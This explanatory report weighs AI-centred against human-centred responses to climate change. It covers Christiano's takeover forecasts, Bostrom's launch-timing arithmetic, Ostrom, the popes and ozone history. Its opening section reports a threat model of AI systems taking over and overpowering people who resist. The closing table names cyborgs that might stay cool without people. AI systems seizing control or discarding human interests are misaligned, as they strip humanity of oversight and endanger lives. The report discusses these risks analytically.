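Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback and joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September, also thinks there is little time. He began his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and people who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought many people might die during a takeover, or soon afterwards if humans were "unable to maintain a habitable environment".

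Christiano puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He puts it near 50% over three years if AI companies take no proactive steps (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). A steady 10% a year would give only 27% over three years, so he apparently expects the danger to grow. In a podcast interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thought that no single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control one.

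Six days before the AI Futures Project's update, Hattiangadi and colleagues wrote that they consider the chance of an AI catastrophe vanishingly small because they see no reason to expect AGI soon. They argue that progress depends on many things, including new designs, hardware, data and training methods, and that any of these could delay it. They say AI may also be unable to improve itself very far without ideas that cognitive science still lacks. They also ask why, if people don't know how to build machines more intelligent than themselves, the machines they do build would know how.

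The bottleneck argument is reasonable. METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range, and AI that doubles the speed of research may still get stuck on a problem that more research doesn't quickly solve. The argument from ignorance is much weaker, since evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of intelligence.

Newer evidence also counts against their claim that nothing makes it even remotely likely that AI systems will work out how to reach AGI. If METR is roughly right, AI already does enough useful research to speed up the development of its successors. This is evidence, though not proof, that the process will continue to superintelligence, and it makes "vanishingly slim" very hard to defend. I think superintelligence before 2030 is a serious possibility, but not a settled one.

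Some people doubt that an AGI would come in time for the climate, so they want emissions to fall by 18% before the end of the decade. But if a superintelligence did arrive in 2028, two more years of emitting 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year would have added less than 0.04°C of warming. Replacing the world's power plants, vehicles and factories would be the slow part, and a country that had spent those two years building gas plants would have more of them to replace.

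Anyone who wants to ease emissions cuts because of forecasts that superintelligence will arrive soon should therefore set an end date for the easing. If the machine hasn't arrived and produced a working remedy by, say, the end of 2028, the full cuts resume. Without such a date, a series of small extensions can turn two years into 15.

### Is climate change a reason to hurry?

Some people might accept all this and conclude that, since warming gets worse every year, the world should build superintelligence as quickly as possible. It helps here to distinguish state risks from step risks, a distinction that EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain situation and accumulates for as long as the situation lasts. For example, the chance that a large asteroid has hit the Earth by 2030 is higher than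 the chance that one has hit by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, as in crossing a minefield, and taking longer over the move doesn't in itself make it more dangerous.

Climate change is mostly a state risk, one that grows the longer a situation lasts, because every year of emissions adds to it. Building the first superintelligence is mainly a step risk, one that comes from making a transition. If a well-behaved superintelligence would end the climate problem, launching it a year sooner would avoid a year of warming but would also give people one less year to make the launch safer.

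As Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises it, a simple model by Binder in 2021 puts the best moment to launch at the point where the proportional gain in safety from waiting equals the yearly background risk. For climate change, a similar rule is:

wait another year if: fall in takeover risk > loss from a year's warming × chance that the launch goes well

Both losses have to be in the same unit. Count a takeover as the loss of everything people would otherwise have had, and measure climate damage as a share of the world's output. At today's rate a year of emissions adds about 0.02°C. With the damage formula in DICE, before any help from AI, going from 2.80°C to 2.82°C costs:

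0.003467 × (2.82² − 2.80²) ≈ 0.0004, or 0.04% of output every year from then on

If a launch has a 10% risk of a takeover and otherwise goes well, a year of preparation is worth the extra warming only if it lowers that risk by at least about 0.035 percentage points, to 9.965% or less.

| Loss from a year's warming | Preparation must lower a 10% risk to |
|---|---|
| 0.04% (DICE) | 9.965% |
| 0.4% (ten times worse) | 9.65% |
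| 4% (a hundred times worse) | 6.5% |

If safety research removed a tenth of the risk each year, the first year would lower it from 10% to 9%. That is enough to justify waiting even if climate damage is ten times worse than DICE assumes, but not if it is a hundred times worse. DICE leaves out the small chance of a climate catastrophe, which is one reason to include the rows with higher damage. The philosopher Toby Ord guessed in 2020 that climate change had about a one-in-1,000 chance of destroying humanity's future over the next century. Spread evenly, that is 0.001% a year, which is too little to change the result.

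The calculation favors the case for hurrying by assuming that a superintelligence would stop all warming on the day of its launch, and that people would do nothing to cut emissions in the meantime. Its weakest assumption in favor of delay is that each year would be spent on useful preparation. If one careful company waits while a careless rival continues, the wait may increase the danger. The break-even point therefore applies to a delay that the leading developers observe together. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, partly because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher.

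Bostrom himself makes a much better argument for moving fairly quickly, and it has little to do with the climate. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. If people now alive have 40 more years on average, and a successful launch would extend this to 1,400, the launch raises their life expectancy whenever:

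(1 − risk of universal death) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below about 97%. If the machine extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, the limit would drop to 33%.

Waiting may make the launch safer, so this doesn't mean that people should launch at a 90% risk. Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually a few years at most. It is longest when safety improves slowly but not very slowly, because fast progress soon makes a launch safe enough, while very slow progress means that waiting adds little safety. In many of the cases he tried, the best plan was to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

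In his simple model, death from ordinary causes takes away about 2.5% of what people have to lose every year. The figure for warming was 0.04%. The two percentages measure somewhat different things, but the first is more than 60 times the second, so there is little doubt that ordinary deaths are the main reason to hurry and that climate change is one of the weaker ones.

Bostrom's reason also has limits. He counts only people who already exist, whereas extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stresses that he has left out other important factors, including the best timing for someone whose main aim is to reduce existential risk. A surgical patient decides for himself, but a few companies would be making this decision for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse.

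People can also reduce their exposure to climate risk without building superintelligence. If they halve emissions, each year of waiting adds 0.01°C of warming instead of 0.02°C, and at net zero it adds almost nothing. If they ease the cuts in the hope of an early rescue by superintelligence, each year of caution in developing it adds more warming.

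## How do human-centred accounts propose to deal with climate risk?

In human-centred accounts, people and their institutions decide how to respond to climate change and do most of the work, and AI is at most a tool. Supporters disagree about why people haven't already done this, variously blaming slow feedback, the fossil fuel industry, the long wait for a world treaty, or a mistaken faith in technology.

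### Gaia 2.0

The account closest to Lovelock's starts from his Gaia hypothesis but looks to people instead of cyborgs for foresight. In *Gaia 2.0*, a short 2018 article, Lenton and Latour point out that life regulated the Earth for 3.5 billion years without planning to. They suggest that people, now that they know what they are doing to the planet, could help to regulate it deliberately and learn from how the older system worked.

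One lesson is recycling. A coral reef thrives in water with few nutrients because one organism's waste becomes another's food. If people recycle a fixed share of a material each time they use it, the average number of uses is:

uses = 1 ÷ (1 − share recycled)

At a recycling rate of 90%, each tonne of material is used 10 times on average, and at 95% it is used 20 times, so the last few per cent matter a great deal. People do almost the opposite with carbon. Burning fossil fuels releases well over 100 times as much CO2 a year as volcanoes do, and most of that CO2 ends up in the air and the sea.

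Recycling alone can't supply a fast-growing industry, however. If battery sales grow by 10% a year and a battery lasts 15 years, the batteries scrapped this year amount to only 24% of this year's sales (1 ÷ 1.1¹⁵). Even with perfect recycling, about three-quarters of the material would have to come from mines until growth slowed.

Another lesson is distributed control. Microbes drive the Earth's major chemical cycles with nobody in charge, and when one species dies out, another takes over its function. Lenton and Latour want a recycling economy to have similar spare capacity, which would also make it less dependent on any single machine or supplier.

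They admit that Gaia is a much poorer guide to controlling the climate. Forests and oceans roughly halve the rate at which CO2 builds up, but the slower processes take thousands or hundreds of thousands of years, and the ice ages suggest that the system is fairly unstable. They therefore rely on politics. Following John Dewey, they say that nobody can know the best policy in advance, so people should improve the sensors that detect mistakes and should correct mistakes faster.

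Better sensors already exist. UNEP uses AI to search satellite images for large methane leaks, then warns governments and companies about them. In 2025 it reported that the share of alerts that got a response had risen from 1% to 12% in a year, which is a big improvement but still left 88% unanswered.

The philosopher Benjamin Bratton puts more weight on the sensors. Gardels's *Planetary Computation And The Pattern That Connects* describes Bratton's idea of "planetary sapience", in which satellites, cables and computer models let the Earth's inhabitants understand the planet as one system. Bratton is right that people know about future warming largely through computer simulations, but action has lagged behind knowledge for decades. *Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) reports that people emitted 872 billion tonnes of fossil CO2 between 1990 and 2019,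 more than in the previous 240 years, and that this added about 0.39°C of warming.

Lenton and Latour know this, and complain that people in power often ignore the information. Their proposal doesn't depend on whether the Gaia hypothesis is true. In a later paper, *Extending the Domain of Freedom*, they note that everyone in climate politics already talks about bringing the Earth back into order by regulating human activity, while the idea that the Earth regulates itself remains controversial.

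### Who is blocking the technology?

Many climate researchers think people already have most of the technology they need. The UN's climate panel reported in 2022 that the cost of solar power and lithium-ion batteries had fallen by about 85% in a decade, and the cost of wind power by 55%. In 2023 it added that the world had enough capital to pay for the transition, but more money was still going into fossil fuels than into climate action.

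Some of the technology needed for net zero is not yet on the market. The IEA's 2021 plan relied on such technology for almost half of the emission cuts in 2050, and its 2023 update still relied on it for about 35%. Cement, steel and long flights are the usual examples of where it is needed. AI could be very useful there, but missing inventions don't explain why people keep building coal plants in places where solar power is cheaper.

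Stoddard and colleagues looked for other explanations in subjects from diplomacy to people's ideas of a good life, and concluded that power was the common factor. In their account of the climate talks, nearly 200 countries have to decide by consensus because they never agreed on voting rules, so a few oil exporters can hold up the rest. Rich countries promised to cut their emissions first and to help poorer ones pay, but did too little of either. This created mistrust, which gave fossil fuel interests in developing countries a good excuse to carry on. Industry lobbying also helps to explain why the Paris Agreement doesn't mention reducing fossil fuel use.

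Their evidence on lobbying is stronger than their general conclusion. They preferred co-authors with a record of criticising orthodox views, which made the review more likely to blame established powers. They also use "power" so broadly, for everything from military strategy to the assumptions in economic models, that almost any failure would fit. Still, they note that fossil fuel companies have changed position when investors, regulators and the public pushed hard enough, so the obstacle can be reduced.

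AI may strengthen the same interests. In the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), the writer Naomi Klein says that Canada built a lot of infrastructure for exporting liquefied gas, but renewables made Asian buyers less interested. She says Canada is now talking about building data centres to justify the infrastructure. Klein wants governments to adopt a Green New Deal, a public plan for getting the economy off fossil fuels.

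Noah Gordon argues in Jacobin that even a well-meaning AI company may not dare to slow down in case its competitors overtake it, and that AI could fix the climate only under public control. A government that owned the technology could direct it at problems with no paying customer, such as carbon removal. But public ownership doesn't guarantee climate action. State-owned companies produce about half of the world's oil, and the governments that own them want the revenue.

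### Acting without waiting for a world treaty

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, thought it was a mistake to wait for one global solution to climate change. She had spent decades studying how people share fisheries, forests and irrigation water. She found many communities that had avoided ruining these resources by making their own rules, watching one another and punishing cheats, mildly at first. The standard theory had predicted that people would ruin them unless a government or a private owner took charge.

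In a 2009 paper for the World Bank, Elinor Ostrom applied her research on shared resources to the climate. She proposed a polycentric approach, in which decision-makers at many levels, from households and cities to states and the UN, act at the same time and with some independence. They can try different policies and copy what works, and people tend to cooperate more when they see others doing their share.

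Ostrom also pointed out that cutting emissions brings local benefits, which weakens the case for free riding. In the earlier example, avoiding a tonne of CO2 cost a country $50 and spared it only $4 of climate damage. But burning less coal also means cleaner air. Jason West and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the lives this saves are worth $50–380 for each tonne of CO2 avoided. Even at the bottom of that range, the country comes out ahead:

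gain from acting alone = $4 + $50 − $50 = $4 a tonne

Health benefits don't give countries a reason to cut or remove every tonne of CO2. A country could get much of the health benefit by fitting filters to its coal plants without cutting CO2, and removing CO2 from the air doesn't improve anyone's lung health. Ostrom acknowledged other problems, including leakage, where a factory escapes one region's rules by moving to another.

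Solar power is probably the best evidence for her view. Germany began paying generously for it in 2000, Chinese companies built huge factories to meet the demand, and panels became cheap for everyone. No treaty required any of this. The process took about two decades, and it worked because the result was a product people wanted to buy.

### Two popes on technical power

Pope Francis wanted cooperation from below as well, though he thought the deeper obstacle was cultural. In *Laudate Deum*, a letter on the climate crisis, he blamed a "technocratic paradigm", the belief that goodness and truth follow automatically from technological and economic power (Francis, 2023). He saw AI as the latest form of this paradigm, because AI's promoters imagine that technology can expand human abilities without limit.

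He called some methods of capturing emissions promising and wanted a faster move to wind and solar power. But he objected to assuming that new technical interventions will solve every future problem, which he called "homicidal pragmatism" and compared to pushing a snowball down a hill. He asked for an energy transition that was efficient, obligatory and easy to monitor, and for world bodies with real authority. He did not want that authority to belong to one person or an elite, so he would have rejected a Green Leviathan.

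He pointed to the campaign against landmines as a model, in which civil society groups pushed governments into a treaty in 1997. The campaign also shows the limits of pressure from below. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, and five European countries have left since December 2025 because they feared Russia. A climate agreement without those three powers would leave out about half of the world's fossil CO2 emissions.

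The Church has since written about AI at greater length. The Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) compares artificial and human intelligence and recalls the biblical duty to "till" and "keep" the earth. In *Magnifica humanitas* (2026), Pope Leo XIV says that AI can serve the care of the planet but uses enormous amounts of energy and water, and that people should sometimes adopt it more slowly. He denies that AI understands what it produces or can bear responsibility. He also warns against a purely technical "salvation", an idea close to what this report calls a saviour.

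Leo's doubts about machine understanding do little to settle the question, since a machine might cool the Earth reliably without understanding it as people do. His argument about alignment is harder to answer. He says that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral, and that technical power gives nobody the right to govern. Both points would hold even if alignment worked perfectly.

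Culture may not have to change first. Francis wrote that lasting change requires cultural change, though he also thought the most effective solutions would come from major political decisions. A family that buys an electric car because it is cheaper cuts its emissions regardless of what it believes about human power.

### What Lovelock left out

Lovelock was much more pessimistic about what people could do. Reviewing *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, Meehan Crist complains that he never considers whether people might stop using fossil fuels in time. Lovelock describes the industrial age as a product of evolution rather than a crime against nature. Crist thinks this makes what happened look inevitable, which leaves no reason to ask who caused the damage or what they owe others.

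The question matters because shares of emissions are so unequal. Stoddard and colleagues put average emissions between 1990 and 2018 at 11.3 tonnes of CO2 per person a year in developed countries and 0.3 tonnes in the least developed ones. A cyborg that cooled the planet would help people in both groups of countries, but it would not compensate a farmer who had already lost her land to the sea.

Lovelock could reply that he was predicting the future, not excusing anyone. But he wasn't a consistent fatalist. Crist also reports that he called the reluctance to use nuclear power "auto-genocide", which makes sense only if people could choose differently. His own career includes one of the best examples of people choosing differently.

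### How people saved the ozone layer

In 1957 Lovelock invented the electron capture detector, which can find tiny traces of certain chemicals in the air. In the early 1970s he took it on a voyage to Antarctica and found chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, everywhere he measured. The amount in the air was close to the total that companies had ever made, which suggested that almost nothing was removing it. He and his colleagues wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard".

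A year later the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where CFCs would eventually go. They drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, which shields living things from that same light:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged, so it can start again and may destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

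Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It required them only to halve their use of CFCs, but they kept tightening it, and rich countries had to stop almost all production by 1996. Poorer countries got more time and a fund to help them pay. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made free riding unattractive. Every country eventually joined. Scientists expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level in about 2066.

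The treaty also helps the climate, because CFCs and some of their replacements trap a lot of heat. A 2016 amendment that phases down one group of replacements should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, compared with letting their use grow. By the earlier estimates, the AI applications that the IEA studied would avoid about 0.04°C.

Lovelock's detector was a tool in the sense used here. It found CFCs that no human sense could detect, but it couldn't show that they were dangerous, and Lovelock wrongly guessed that they weren't. Other people had to work out the chemistry, argue with the industry and agree on limits.

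### Where carbon differs

Carbon is harder to phase out than CFCs, most obviously because there is so much more of it. World production of CFCs peaked at a little over a million tonnes a year. Fossil fuels and industry emit more than 30,000 times that weight of CO2 each year, and fossil fuels still supply about 80% of the world's energy.

The incentives to phase out CFCs were also unusually strong. DuPont, the largest producer, resisted regulation for years but could make money from the substitutes. Oil companies have no similar advantage in solar power. Governments also had a strong selfish motive. In a 2007 comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, Cass Sunstein cited an official estimate that the Montreal Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer. The country would have gained about $1.4 trillion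 even if it had acted alone. Climate policy rarely offers a country comparable gains.

Another difference is that the ozone layer slowly repairs itself once people stop releasing CFCs, whereas ending CO2 emissions only stops the temperature from rising.

Electricity has become more like the ozone case, because clean substitutes are now often cheaper and large companies profit from selling them. Since January 2026, the EU has also used trade to discourage free riding, through a carbon charge on imports of steel, cement and a few other goods. Oil for aircraft and coal for steel still look much more like the old carbon problem.

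### The record of human effort

People who put their hopes in AI can raise the serious objection that fossil emissions have risen by about two-thirds since 1990, even though people have been trying the human-centred approach throughout that time. Even Britain has cut its emissions by an average of only about 2% a year, while UNEP's benchmark requires global cuts of 5.7% a year.

Francis says that emissions might have risen even further without the climate agreements, and there is some evidence for this. UNEP said in 2025 that its projections of warming this century had fallen to 2.8°C, from 3–3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement ten years earlier. Some of that improvement comes from changes in method, and nobody can say exactly how much is due to policy, but the part due to policy is probably larger than any saving that researchers have yet estimated for AI.

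Governments have also kept some of their promises. Stoddard and colleagues find full legal compliance with the emission limits in the Kyoto Protocol. But the limits were weak and covered only some countries, so the world's emissions rose anyway. Persuading governments to promise enough is a different problem from making them keep their promises. Better technology can ease the first problem by making the promised cuts cheaper.

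The past three decades are a good reason to doubt that people will act fast enough, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to do better, since its inventions would depend on the same people.

### AI centred on the planet

Pérez-Ortiz agrees that people should stay in charge but thinks a purely human focus is too narrow. Only 16–26% of AI ethics guidelines deal explicitly with other species or the environment, and those that do mostly describe nature as valuable for its usefulness to people. She proposes "planet-centred AI", in which designers treat the limits of ecosystems as constraints from the start.

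Her example of what goes wrong is a drone that helps farmers use less pesticide. It does well in every field test. But small farmers can't afford it, so it gives an advantage to large single-crop farms, which depend most on pesticides.

To catch such effects, she wants designers to take several steps that they now usually skip:

1. Before building anything, map the system that the AI will affect, including who makes the decisions and who has to live with them.
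2. Write down how the AI's output is supposed to change what happens, and what might cancel the benefit.
3. Compare the AI with a simple rule, or with no AI at all.
4. After launch, watch the wider effects, and decide in advance what would make you change the system or withdraw it.

The rebound effect from driverless cars shows why the second step matters. Studies that Pérez-Ortiz cites find that automation cuts a vehicle's operating emissions by 21% on average. They also find that people might travel 2% to 47% further, which at the upper end would more than cancel the saving. One of the studies found that driverless electric cars may emit about 8% more over their lifetime than ordinary electric ones.

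For problems as complex as climate change, she wants AI to help people explore possible futures instead of making decisions automatically. She cites an analysis of a world model in which six of 21 proposed policies produced most of the improvement, with changes in energy, inequality and poverty mattering most. An AI used only to improve wind forecasts would not produce this kind of finding.

One objection is that a human-centred approach would protect the planet anyway, since people need it. Pérez-Ortiz answers that designers would then notice environmental damage only once it began to hurt people, which may be too late. That is a good reason to measure ecosystems directly, but a far-sighted human-centred designer could do the same. The main difference between the two approaches is how they treat things that people could manage without. A machine scored only on human losses would give no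 value to a rare frog that nobody uses, and may drain the frog's marsh for a small gain. A fixed limit would protect the marsh. Francis proposes something similar in his "situated anthropocentrism", in which human beings stay at the centre but human life makes no sense without other creatures. People still have to choose the limits in both cases.

She also makes a prediction that she calls falsifiable: in tangled problems, AI optimised for a narrow goal is more likely to destabilise the whole system than to stabilise it. This would be hard to test on the climate as a whole, though researchers could compare smaller projects. Her method also depends on companies agreeing to do slower and more expensive work, which brings back the political obstacle. She herself expects more capable AI to amplify whatever course societies are already on.

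### How the accounts compare

The human-centred accounts are easier to combine with one another than with Lovelock's. A city could act without waiting for a treaty, measure the results with better sensors, and use whatever the AI companies invent. Its residents could vote out politicians who ignored the results. But the city couldn't count on help from Lovelock's cyborgs, because that would depend on what the cyborgs turned out to want.

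| Account | Who acts | Main obstacle | AI's role | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovelock | Cyborgs, with people's help at first | People are too slow and limited | Partner, in practice close to a guardian | Cyborgs tolerate the heat, or stay cool without people |
| AI companies | AI invents, and people or robots build | Missing or expensive technology | Tool, or saviour if people stop trying | The inventions come late, or growth raises emissions first |
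| Gaia 2.0 | Scientists, citizens and governments | Slow correction of mistakes | Part of the sensors and models | People in power ignore the warnings |
| Political accounts | Voters, movements and governments | Vested interests and weak institutions | Tool that may also strengthen those interests | The interests win, or key technologies are still missing |
| Polycentric action | Cities, states, companies and households | Waiting for one global solution | Tool for measuring and sharing results | Emissions move elsewhere, and costly cuts go undone |
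| The popes | Everyone, through politics and changed habits | Faith in unlimited technical power | Tool under public control | The culture changes too slowly |
| Planet-centred AI | AI designers, with experts and communities | Narrow goals that ignore wider effects | Aid to foresight | Companies won't pay for it, or nobody foresees the harm |
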